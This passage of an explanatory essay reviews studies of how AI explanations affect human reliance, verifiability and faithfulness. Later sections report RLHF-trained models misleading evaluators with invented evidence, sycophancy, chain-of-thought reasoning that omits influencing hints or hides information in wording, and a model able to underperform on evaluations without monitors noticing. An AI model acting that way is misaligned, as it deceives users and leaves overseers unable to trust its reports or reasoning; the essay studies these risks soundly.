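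In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. One analysis, covering 4,589 participants, compared people who had an AI with explanations to people who had no AI. The people with the AI did better by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. That difference reflects the combined benefit of the AI's answers and explanations, and the answers could account for nearly all of it.

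The other analysis, which covers 7,706 participants, isolates the effect of explanations by comparing people whose AI gave explanations with people whose AI did not. Explanations improved scores by only 0.09 standard deviations. If scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, explanations would add about one correct answer in 100, while an AI with explanations would add about six compared with no AI.

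Even that one extra answer may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomisation and selective reporting. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk ones, where it was not statistically significant. The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Lists of influential features, similar examples from the data, and descriptions of what would have changed the AI's answer all had small or negligible effects on average.

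Haag measured accuracy, so his averages cannot show whether people got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Gains when the AI is right can cancel out losses when it is wrong, as happened with the beer reviews. If the AI in these studies was usually better than the participants, explanations that only made people agree with it more often would also produce a small gain like this one. The meta-analysis covers only decisions between set options and leaves out studies in which people saw explanations after a task in order to learn from them.

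*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies of trust and found a correlation of 0.194 (0.196 in its table) between how explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability would account for less than 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied more across the studies than chance would explain, so this average may not describe any particular kind of system very well.

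It is hard to say what this correlation ought to be, so a weak one is not necessarily a disappointment for explainable AI, though people sometimes cite it as one. A good explanation should raise trust in a reliable system and lower trust in an unreliable one, so perfect explanations could produce a correlation of zero across studies that included both. A strong positive correlation could mean that explanations make people trust systems whether or not they are reliable. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so they also don't show whether anyone's decisions changed.

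| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with an AI and the better of the two alone | −0.23 standard deviations |
| Haag | People with an explained AI and people with no AI | 0.52 standard deviations |
| Haag | People with an explained AI and people with an unexplained AI | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Atf and Lewis | How explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it | Correlation of 0.194 |

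### Explanations written by language models

Most of the explanations in these studies were highlighted words, charts or lists of features. A language model can instead explain its answer in a few clear sentences, which people find easier to follow. That could help them use the explanation or just make the answer more persuasive.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how AI explanations affect decisions with 320 people. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was right about two-thirds of the time on the students and about three-quarters on the census. One group for each task saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw a neutral,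 persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot, and participants could answer only when it was complete. After each of the 20 cases, they learned whether they had been right.

Marusich and colleagues expected that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with the prediction alone, only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance. The increase with the persuasive explanations was close to significant, and the extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggeration unconvincing. They did slow people down, even though timing started only once the full text was on the screen.

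Relying more on an AI that is usually right should improve people's scores, so Marusich and colleagues looked separately at the cases where it was right and where it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right. With explanations, people also followed wrong predictions more often, and in some groups this increase was at least as large as the increase for right ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and each participant saw only about six wrong predictions, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. It does match the results with beer reviews and logic questions five years earlier.

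Another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), looks more favourable to explanations at first. In it, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. None were professionals, but all had bought or evaluated used cars before. Each person judged 16 cars from online listings, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which had seen the photographs and technical details. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right about 75% of them.

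All participants saw the AI's overall verdict, and some also saw a written explanation. Half of those with an explanation and half of those without one saw two further verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Explanations increased the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points. People accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

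This is an improvement in appropriate reliance by Mishra and colleagues' measure, because people made more correct decisions. They did so by accepting more good advice, and there is no sign that they got better at catching errors. Each person saw only about four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement or decline.

Showing the separate verdicts had a clearer drawback. People accepted more correct advice (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but rejected less wrong advice (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The change came entirely from cars whose photograph and technical verdicts agreed. People seem to have treated this agreement as confirmation, as they might if two mechanics agreed. But both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. Seeing the two verdicts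 conflict did not change people's decisions.

The experiment also shows that the benefit of giving people more information depends on how often the AI is right. People who saw the most information, with separate verdicts and explanations, accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only the overall verdict, by 9.6 percentage points, but rejected wrong advice less often, by 8.4 points. The AI was right in three-quarters of the cases, so the first change added 7.2 points to their overall accuracy and the second subtracted 2.1, for a net gain of 5.1. If the AI had been right half the time, the same two changes would have raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. If it had been right a quarter of the time, they would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

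Even the group with the most information made the correct decision only 66.9% of the time, when they would have been right about 75% of the time by accepting every AI verdict. They could not tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones but still rejected some of them. Explanations helped mainly by getting people to reject fewer of the AI's answers.

### Why people agree more, and when they don't

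Across these experiments, explanations often make people agree with an AI more, but there is much less evidence that they help people recognise its mistakes. Whether more agreement improves decisions depends mostly on whether the AI is better than the person using it. Bansal's experiments and the newer ones with language models fit this pattern fairly well, although the explanations ranged from highlighted words to whole paragraphs.

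One possible reason is that an explanation can make people both more careful and more trusting. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw SHAP scores with the AI's answers. The model was so accurate that the researchers had to alter some of its input to produce clear errors. They measured how often people gave up a correct first judgment for wrong advice.

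People who found the AI more transparent adopted wrong advice less often, once the researchers had allowed for other factors. But these people also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with adopting wrong advice more often. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but could only measure people's attitudes to the AI, which they did in a survey after the task. People generally inclined to defer to software might score high on all of these measures. It is therefore plausible that these attitudes affect how often people adopt wrong advice, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers also found no similar effects on people's willingness to adopt correct advice, where the explanations in Mishra's experiment had their clearest effect.

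The apartment experiments do not fit the pattern. People who saw the model's formula followed the model no more closely on ordinary apartments, and they corrected its worst mistakes less, apparently because the formula distracted them from the apartment itself. Jabbour's study of clinicians does not fit well either, since explanations slightly reduced the harm from biased models, if they had any effect. In Bansal's experiment with book reviews, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, so explanations do not always cause overreliance.

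Some studies report that explanations improve decisions. Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) reported an improvement in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports an improvement, but it included only cases in which the AI's diagnosis was correct, so participants could get a perfect score by agreeing with the AI without thinking. The researchers acknowledged this and recommended testing wrong advice as well.

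Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations did not help people catch errors because the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict on a car's price but contained no new evidence about the car. A buyer who was unsure whether €9,000 was too much for a ten-year-old hatchback could read why the AI had rated the price as fair and still have no independent way to check.

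## When people can check an explanation

According to *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), most explanations, like those in Mishra's car experiment, give people no way to check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify.

### Mazes, maps and film reviews

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI answers that a large maze has a way through. Someone who sees only this answer has to accept it, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than finding a route. The person then has to solve only the mazes where the drawn route fails. Together, the two could do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

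Many problems in computer science are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. For example, it can take a very long time to find out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once. The finished map is called a certificate, and Fok and Weld think useful explanations work the same way.

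Most explanations of AI answers don't let people check the answer without doing the whole task themselves. Suppose an AI rates a film review as positive and highlights a passage praising the special effects. The highlighting looks convincing, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. To find that out, a reader has to read the rest of the review. But if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a reader can check the answer against a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia.

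An explanation can also expose a mistake. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer because of a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld think explanations rarely help in this way, because AI models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. Even a bad reason does not prove the answer is wrong, so the doctor still has to examine the scan from the beginning.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanations let people verify the answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanations did not allow this. In 21 of those, people with the AI failed to beat the better of people alone and the AI alone, and in the remaining three they beat both even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results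 were public. A stricter test would establish how easy an answer is to check before anyone knows whether the explanation helped.

People can check some answers only partly. If an AI drew a route that covered 90% of the way through a maze, it would still save work. A route that crosses a wall shows that the AI made a mistake, but not that the maze has no solution. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit is little help, and Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if the AI drew the shortest route to all three. Loan decisions are even harder to check. A loan officer can check whether the AI used the right income, but no explanation can let the officer verify that an applicant will repay, because that depends partly on things that have not happened yet.

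This account gives explanations a different role from the one they have in premise 3. People who follow the route learn about the maze but almost nothing about how the AI solves mazes. The route can be useful even if the AI found its answer another way, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. If they are right, explanations can improve reliance without helping anyone understand the system, but only in tasks where people can check the answers. Fok and Weld do not extend this claim to other uses of explanations, such as helping engineers find faults in a model.

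### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the value of being right, though not necessarily consciously. People can accept the answer without effort, do the task themselves, or check the AI's work. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations in many earlier experiments did not. For example, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient of a meal takes about as much effort as guessing the total.

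They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route it gave went through a wall. The researchers set the difficulty of the mazes and explanations in advance, so their results test the idea better than Fok and Weld's list does.

In small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. The second study gave people the same information in a less convenient form, with the route written beside the maze in words ("left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who had no explanation. In the third study, the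 highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though each saw only about three wrong answers.

The other two studies were about benefits. In one, 114 people solved large mazes, earning one cent for each correct answer in half of the study and 50 cents in the other half. They accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents. In the last study, 76 people could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or accept fewer credits to see its explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one.

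These results fit the theory well, but the explanations were ideal for checking, because every mistake appeared as a line through a wall. A list of SHAP scores has no such visible sign of a mistake. The mazes also had definite answers, and mistakes had very minor consequences for participants. The studies show that people check more when checking is easy and more is at stake. They don't show whether anyone could design an explanation of a loan decision that is as easy to check.

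### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose an AI makes errors in 20% of cases, each error costs $1, and a check catches 90% of them. On average, checking a case is worth 0.20 × 0.90 × $1, or 18 cents. If a check takes 30 cents' worth of a person's time, it makes sense to accept the AI's answer without checking. An explanation that cuts this cost to 10 cents makes checking worthwhile, with a gain of 8 cents per case. But if an explanation cuts it only to 20 cents, the person should still skip the check, even though checking is a third cheaper. An experiment could therefore find no effect from an explanation that makes the AI's answers easier to check.

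Suppose the developer improves the AI so that it makes errors in only 5% of cases. A check is then worth 4.5 cents, which no longer covers its 10-cent cost. Checking would pay again if a better explanation cut that cost below 4.5 cents, or if each error cost more than about $2.22.

With the improved AI, people are better off even though more errors get through. With the old AI, someone who checks every case misses two errors per 100 cases. The average cost is 12 cents per case, of which 10 cents is for checking. With the new AI, someone who checks nothing lets through five errors per 100 cases, at an average cost of 5 cents per case. A researcher who measured overreliance as the share of the AI's errors that people accept would see it rise from 10% to 100%.

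The example assumes that people never reject a right answer. If they reject 5% of the right answers they check, and each of those mistakes also costs $1, checking the old AI is worth 14 cents instead of 18. Checking 100 of the new AI's answers would prevent 4.5 errors on average but cause 4.75, so it would do more harm than good even if checking were free.

Overreliance can therefore be a reasonable way to save effort. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, and that decision is still reasonable on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

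Automation bias is different, because it makes people favour the machine's suggestion even when they have good evidence against it or could easily check. One way to tell the two apart is to change what people gain or lose by checking and see whether their behaviour changes. In the maze studies it did, which suggests that bias was not the whole explanation. But people can respond to such changes and still choose badly. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people consulted the AI less when money was at stake but remained far too confident in its answers. To decide sensibly when to check, people need a roughly correct idea of how often the AI is wrong.

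The value of checking also depends on who bears the cost of errors. If wrongly refusing a loan costs the bank $1 and the applicant $10, a check on the improved AI is worth 4.5 cents to the bank but 49.5 cents to the bank and the applicant combined. A loan officer who skips the check may therefore be making a sensible choice for the bank at the applicant's expense.

People who never check also cannot notice when a system gets worse, as happened to the officers of the *Royal Majesty*. Checking a random one in 20 cases would show over time whether the error rate had risen. At 10 cents per check, this would cost an average of half a cent per case.

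Knowing where a system makes its errors can make checking worthwhile again. Suppose the improved AI is wrong about 17% of self-employed applicants, a fifth of the total, and 2% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is still 5%, but a check is now worth 15.3 cents for a self-employed applicant and 1.8 cents for anyone else. An officer who knows this should check only the self-employed applicants. This is the kind of understanding that premise 2 describes, though the officer could also get it from a table of past results.

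### Verbal and visual puzzles

Language models can write an explanation for almost any answer, but the explanations may be easier to check in some tasks than in others. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with an AI's answers, six of which were right. Students who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw a language model's explanations scored 72.5%.

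The AI alone would have scored 60%, so this is one of the few experiments in which people given explanations beat the AI. Students accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers with explanations and 62.5% without. Explanations also helped them correct more of its wrong answers, but still only 47.5%, compared with 27.5% without.

The results were very different for visual puzzles in which people have to work out the missing pattern in a grid. In an experiment with 100 students, those who saw only the AI's answer scored 53.5%, and those who also saw a written explanation scored 57.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after it, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

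This contrast could arise because some explanations are easier to check than others. Readers can compare an explanation of a logic question with the sentences in the question, but they have to translate a written description of shapes back into a picture, as they do with the written directions for the maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but they also point out that the experiments differed in the AI models and the quality of the explanations, so the type of puzzle may not be the cause.

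Other results with logic questions fit this account less well. Explanations written by experts on the test raised scores only to 55.5%. Bansal's experiment also used questions from this test and found no benefit from arguments written by a person. Fok and Weld list those arguments among the explanations that do not allow verification, but it is not obvious why a language model's arguments should be so much easier to verify. The model's arguments may have been clearer. Students rated their clarity 4.40 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.70 for the experts' explanations.

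The groups were also small, with only 20 students for each kind of help in both of the larger experiments, and Cohen and colleagues did not calculate beforehand how many people they needed. In a group that small, one student who answers nine questions correctly instead of four raises the average by 2.5 percentage points. That is far too little to explain the 24-point difference on the logic questions, but the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger. The experiment on visual puzzles could easily have missed a modest benefit.

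The "persuasion paradox" in the paper's title is that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably improving their accuracy. The paper's results on logic questions are an exception, and it concludes that the best kind of help depends on the task.

### Designs that prompt people to check

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three ways to do this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Depending on the design, people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

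When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. The figure was 27% with the three designs and 49% without any AI, so the designs recovered a little less than half of the lost accuracy. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

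Across all cases, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with these designs and 56% with immediate explanations. They did much better with these designs when the AI was wrong, so they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. They also found the designs more complex. The more people liked and trusted a version of the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a company that relied on customer ratings might well choose a design that encourages overreliance.

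Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the designs mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got the whole replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among people with less of this trait, it rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient to remove, so the designs may favour people who enjoy effortful thinking only on the harder part of the task.

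Tim Miller, whose survey showed how people explain things to each other, made a more radical proposal in 2023. In what he calls evaluative AI, the system presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one. A loan officer would see the evidence for approving or refusing an application and then decide. This is similar to drawing the routes to all three exits of the maze. Fok and Weld think evaluative AI could stop people from fixing on the first answer they see, but designs like this take more effort to use. The officer would have to think about every application, including the many that the AI would have got right.

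Bansal's explanations that added the case for a second answer were a step in this direction, but they did not significantly improve people's scores.

Another option is to keep the recommendation and show its sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people accepted fewer of a language model's wrong answers, and more of its right ones, when the answers came with sources. Yet in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report that participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suspect that much of the benefit came from seeing the name of a credible source. If so, people could be misled by a system that cites credible sources for claims those sources do not support.

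Warren and colleagues made evidence easier to reach in a study they released in January 2026. They asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had got wrong. For each claim, participants could open two short documents on the same screen and then either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

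Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. These figures were about the same whether participants saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither. Those who saw no explanation were more likely to open all the documents, and those who trusted the AI more relied less on the evidence. The study cannot show how much the evidence helped, because every group had access to it. Participants could also ask for more research without penalty, whereas a fact-checker who did so for every doubtful claim would publish very little.

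In a pilot for the study, people who were asked whether each claim was true read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers had to change the question and add a five-minute limit to get people to pay attention to the AI. If evidence is good enough to settle a question and short enough to read, people may not need the AI's verdict. The AI would then be useful mainly for finding the evidence.

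Warnings require less of people. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered two law school logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw red highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. A fourth group saw the model's reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table gives the results for logic questions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

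| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | Switched to right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 62% |
| No final answer | 58% | 63% |

Removing the answer and highlighting each made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people reject more right advice, though those differences could be due to chance. If those differences are real, highlighting would be a poor choice for an accurate AI. In 100 disagreements where the AI was right 80 times, highlighting would make people reject about 11 more right answers and only about four more wrong ones. None of the changes significantly improved people's final accuracy on the logic questions.

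Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, and it did not do so for the jar estimates. It took people hardly any extra time, while removing the final answer nearly doubled the time they spent on advice about the jars, relative to their first attempt. But Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this balance across the two tasks, and one significant result among 12 could easily be luck. A reminder also contains no information about whether a particular answer is right. Each participant saw it at most four times, and Bo and colleagues expect that people who see the same warning every day will learn to ignore it.

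## Whether an explanation is true of the system

A loan officer cannot check a model's refusal the way people can check a route through a maze. An explanation of the refusal can mainly give her an idea of what the model responds to. That idea will help her with the next applicant only if the explanation is faithful, as premise 4 requires.

### Convincing, correct and faithful

Suppose a language model refuses a loan to a café owner. The refusal is right, because the café's accounts show that it has just lost the contract that brought in most of its income. But the model did not respond to the accounts. It refused because the application arrived at three in the morning, and people who applied at night had often defaulted in its training data. The table compares three explanations that the model might produce. (In this example, moving house has nothing to do with repayment.)

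| Explanation | Convinces the officer | Supports the refusal | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The café has lost its main contract | Yes | Yes | No |
| The application arrived at 3 a.m. | No | Barely | Yes |
| The owner has moved house twice in five years | Yes | No | No |

The explanation about the contract does no harm for this applicant, but it may mislead the officer about the next café owner, who has healthy accounts and also applies at night. She now believes that the model analyses accounts thoroughly, so she may take its refusal as a sign of a problem she has missed. The explanation about the time of day would have warned her, although it sounds so odd that she might have ignored it.

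To find out which explanation is faithful, researchers have to change the model or its input and see what happens, because they can't tell from the wording.

### Heat maps that ignored the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, depend on what the network has learned. A trained network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. The researchers replaced these with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output, and drew the maps again. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change.

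Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomised. Plain gradient maps, which show how much the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, did change. With some other methods, the numbers behind the map changed but the picture looked much the same. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several parts of the network.

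In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to read it. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. People may have found such maps convincing because they expected to see an outline of the bird.

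A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), used pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. This time Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed. The result of the test therefore depends on the pictures as well as the method. If a photograph contains little besides one bird, a good map and a useless one may look alike. Passing does not prove that a map is faithful either. A map can change when the network's weights change and still misrepresent what they do, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

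### An accurate explanation that hid race and gender

Some methods explain a model by imitating it with a short list of rules. Researchers often judge such a list by its fidelity, or how often its rules give the same answer as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that even perfect fidelity does not guarantee that the list is faithful to how the model reaches its answers.

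Their proof uses two features that always match. Suppose everyone in one district belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in the next district belongs to another. If a model refuses loans by ethnicity, an explanation that mentions only the district will correctly predict its decision for every applicant. The explanation is still false, and its predictions could be wrong once someone moves from one district to the other.

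Lakkaraju and Bastani then tried to mislead people in this way. They built a model that used race and gender to judge whether defendants were safe to release on bail. They had surveyed 47 law students, who least wanted such a model to use these features and most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates. They wrote three explanations that each matched the model's decisions on more than 97% of test cases. They then showed each of 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

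| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules, which used race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four features | 70% |
| An explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences were very large, and they appeared despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. When six other students could examine the model through an interactive tool, for example by checking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it. This suggests that letting readers choose the comparison helps, though six people are too few to show how much.

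Deliberately deceptive explanations can also persuade people more than accurate ones, according to a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues that Marusich and colleagues cite.

### Training on human approval

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to deceive, but developers could get a similar result without meaning to. Developers usually train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. If people cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both equally.

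In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program it wrote. Evaluators approved of the models' output more often after RLHF, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the output was rarely more correct. In one of the two experiments with stories, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

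These results look weaker after the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code. The reward model was not given the stories at all, and the language model was given only their beginnings, which were too short to settle the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Chandna and his co-authors rebuilt one setup with the full stories and a newer language model, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how often it happens.

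Wen's experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but it shows what can happen when nothing in the training distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Training on explanations may often have the same problem. A person who rates the letter to the café owner can judge whether it is clear and its facts are right, but cannot see what made the model refuse. Their approval would then not directly reward the model for giving a faithful explanation.

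More recent work on RLHF has concentrated on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a small preference can grow. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, so that the odds of agreement are 3 to 7, and the reward model gives agreement a slightly higher score than correction. In the standard description of RLHF, each extra unit of training pressure multiplies those odds by the same factor. If the factor is two, the model agrees 46% of the time after one unit, 63% after two and 77% after three. If the reward model prefers corrections, the same pressure makes the model agree less. (This assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another. With more varied scores, a few very highly rated answers can reverse the direction.)

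Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on a notable share of test prompts. They propose a penalty just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. A developer can apply it because it is fairly easy to see whether an answer agrees with the user. Before applying a similar penalty to unfaithful explanations, a developer would need a way to recognise them.

Training a model on people's approval can also reward statements that are true but misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of a model's answers that got the top rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. On shopping questions, the trained model produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and more often used true statements to give a false impression.

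### Planting a hint

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it is, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say C. Then they ask again, adding a sentence such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in this subject believes the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the new reasoning mentions the professor.

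*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known results, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate openness. In a related experiment, models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

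Young ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not do clearly better. It also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those that gave a professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. This result is awkward for anyone worried about sycophancy, because the reasoning was least informative about social pressure.

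DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this study, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the two studies may have differed in what counted as an acknowledgment. That last difference can change the result a lot, so a single percentage for a model's faithfulness means little unless readers know how it was measured. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young had different automatic judges grade the same reasoning. One model ranked first under a method that began by searching for key phrases, and seventh when a language model judged whether the answer depended on the hint.

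Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but in either case users don't learn about the hint when the answer omits it.

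The test has other weaknesses. Language models can give different answers to the same question, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so some switches may be unrelated to the hint. Young used settings meant to limit this variation, but asked each question only once without a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might make a model look again at option B and find a good argument for it. If that argument produced the answer, the reasoning would be incomplete but not false.

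A model can also pass the test and be unfaithful in a way that hints don't reveal. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three kinds of unfaithful reasoning, each of which needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification for it. Planted hints can expose this.
- The model needs to write something in order to compute its answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can look for this by deleting or corrupting parts of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as it should.
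- The model hides information in its choice or order of words. If a paraphrase with the same meaning makes its answers worse, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

By mid-October 2026, according to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer had published results that covered all three.

Newer models may make the problem harder. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and its other tests suggested that the model broke safety rules less often than its predecessor. A chain of thought with nothing incriminating in it is therefore weaker evidence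 of good behaviour, although being able to hide reasoning does not mean that a model ordinarily does so.

### Predicting the next answer

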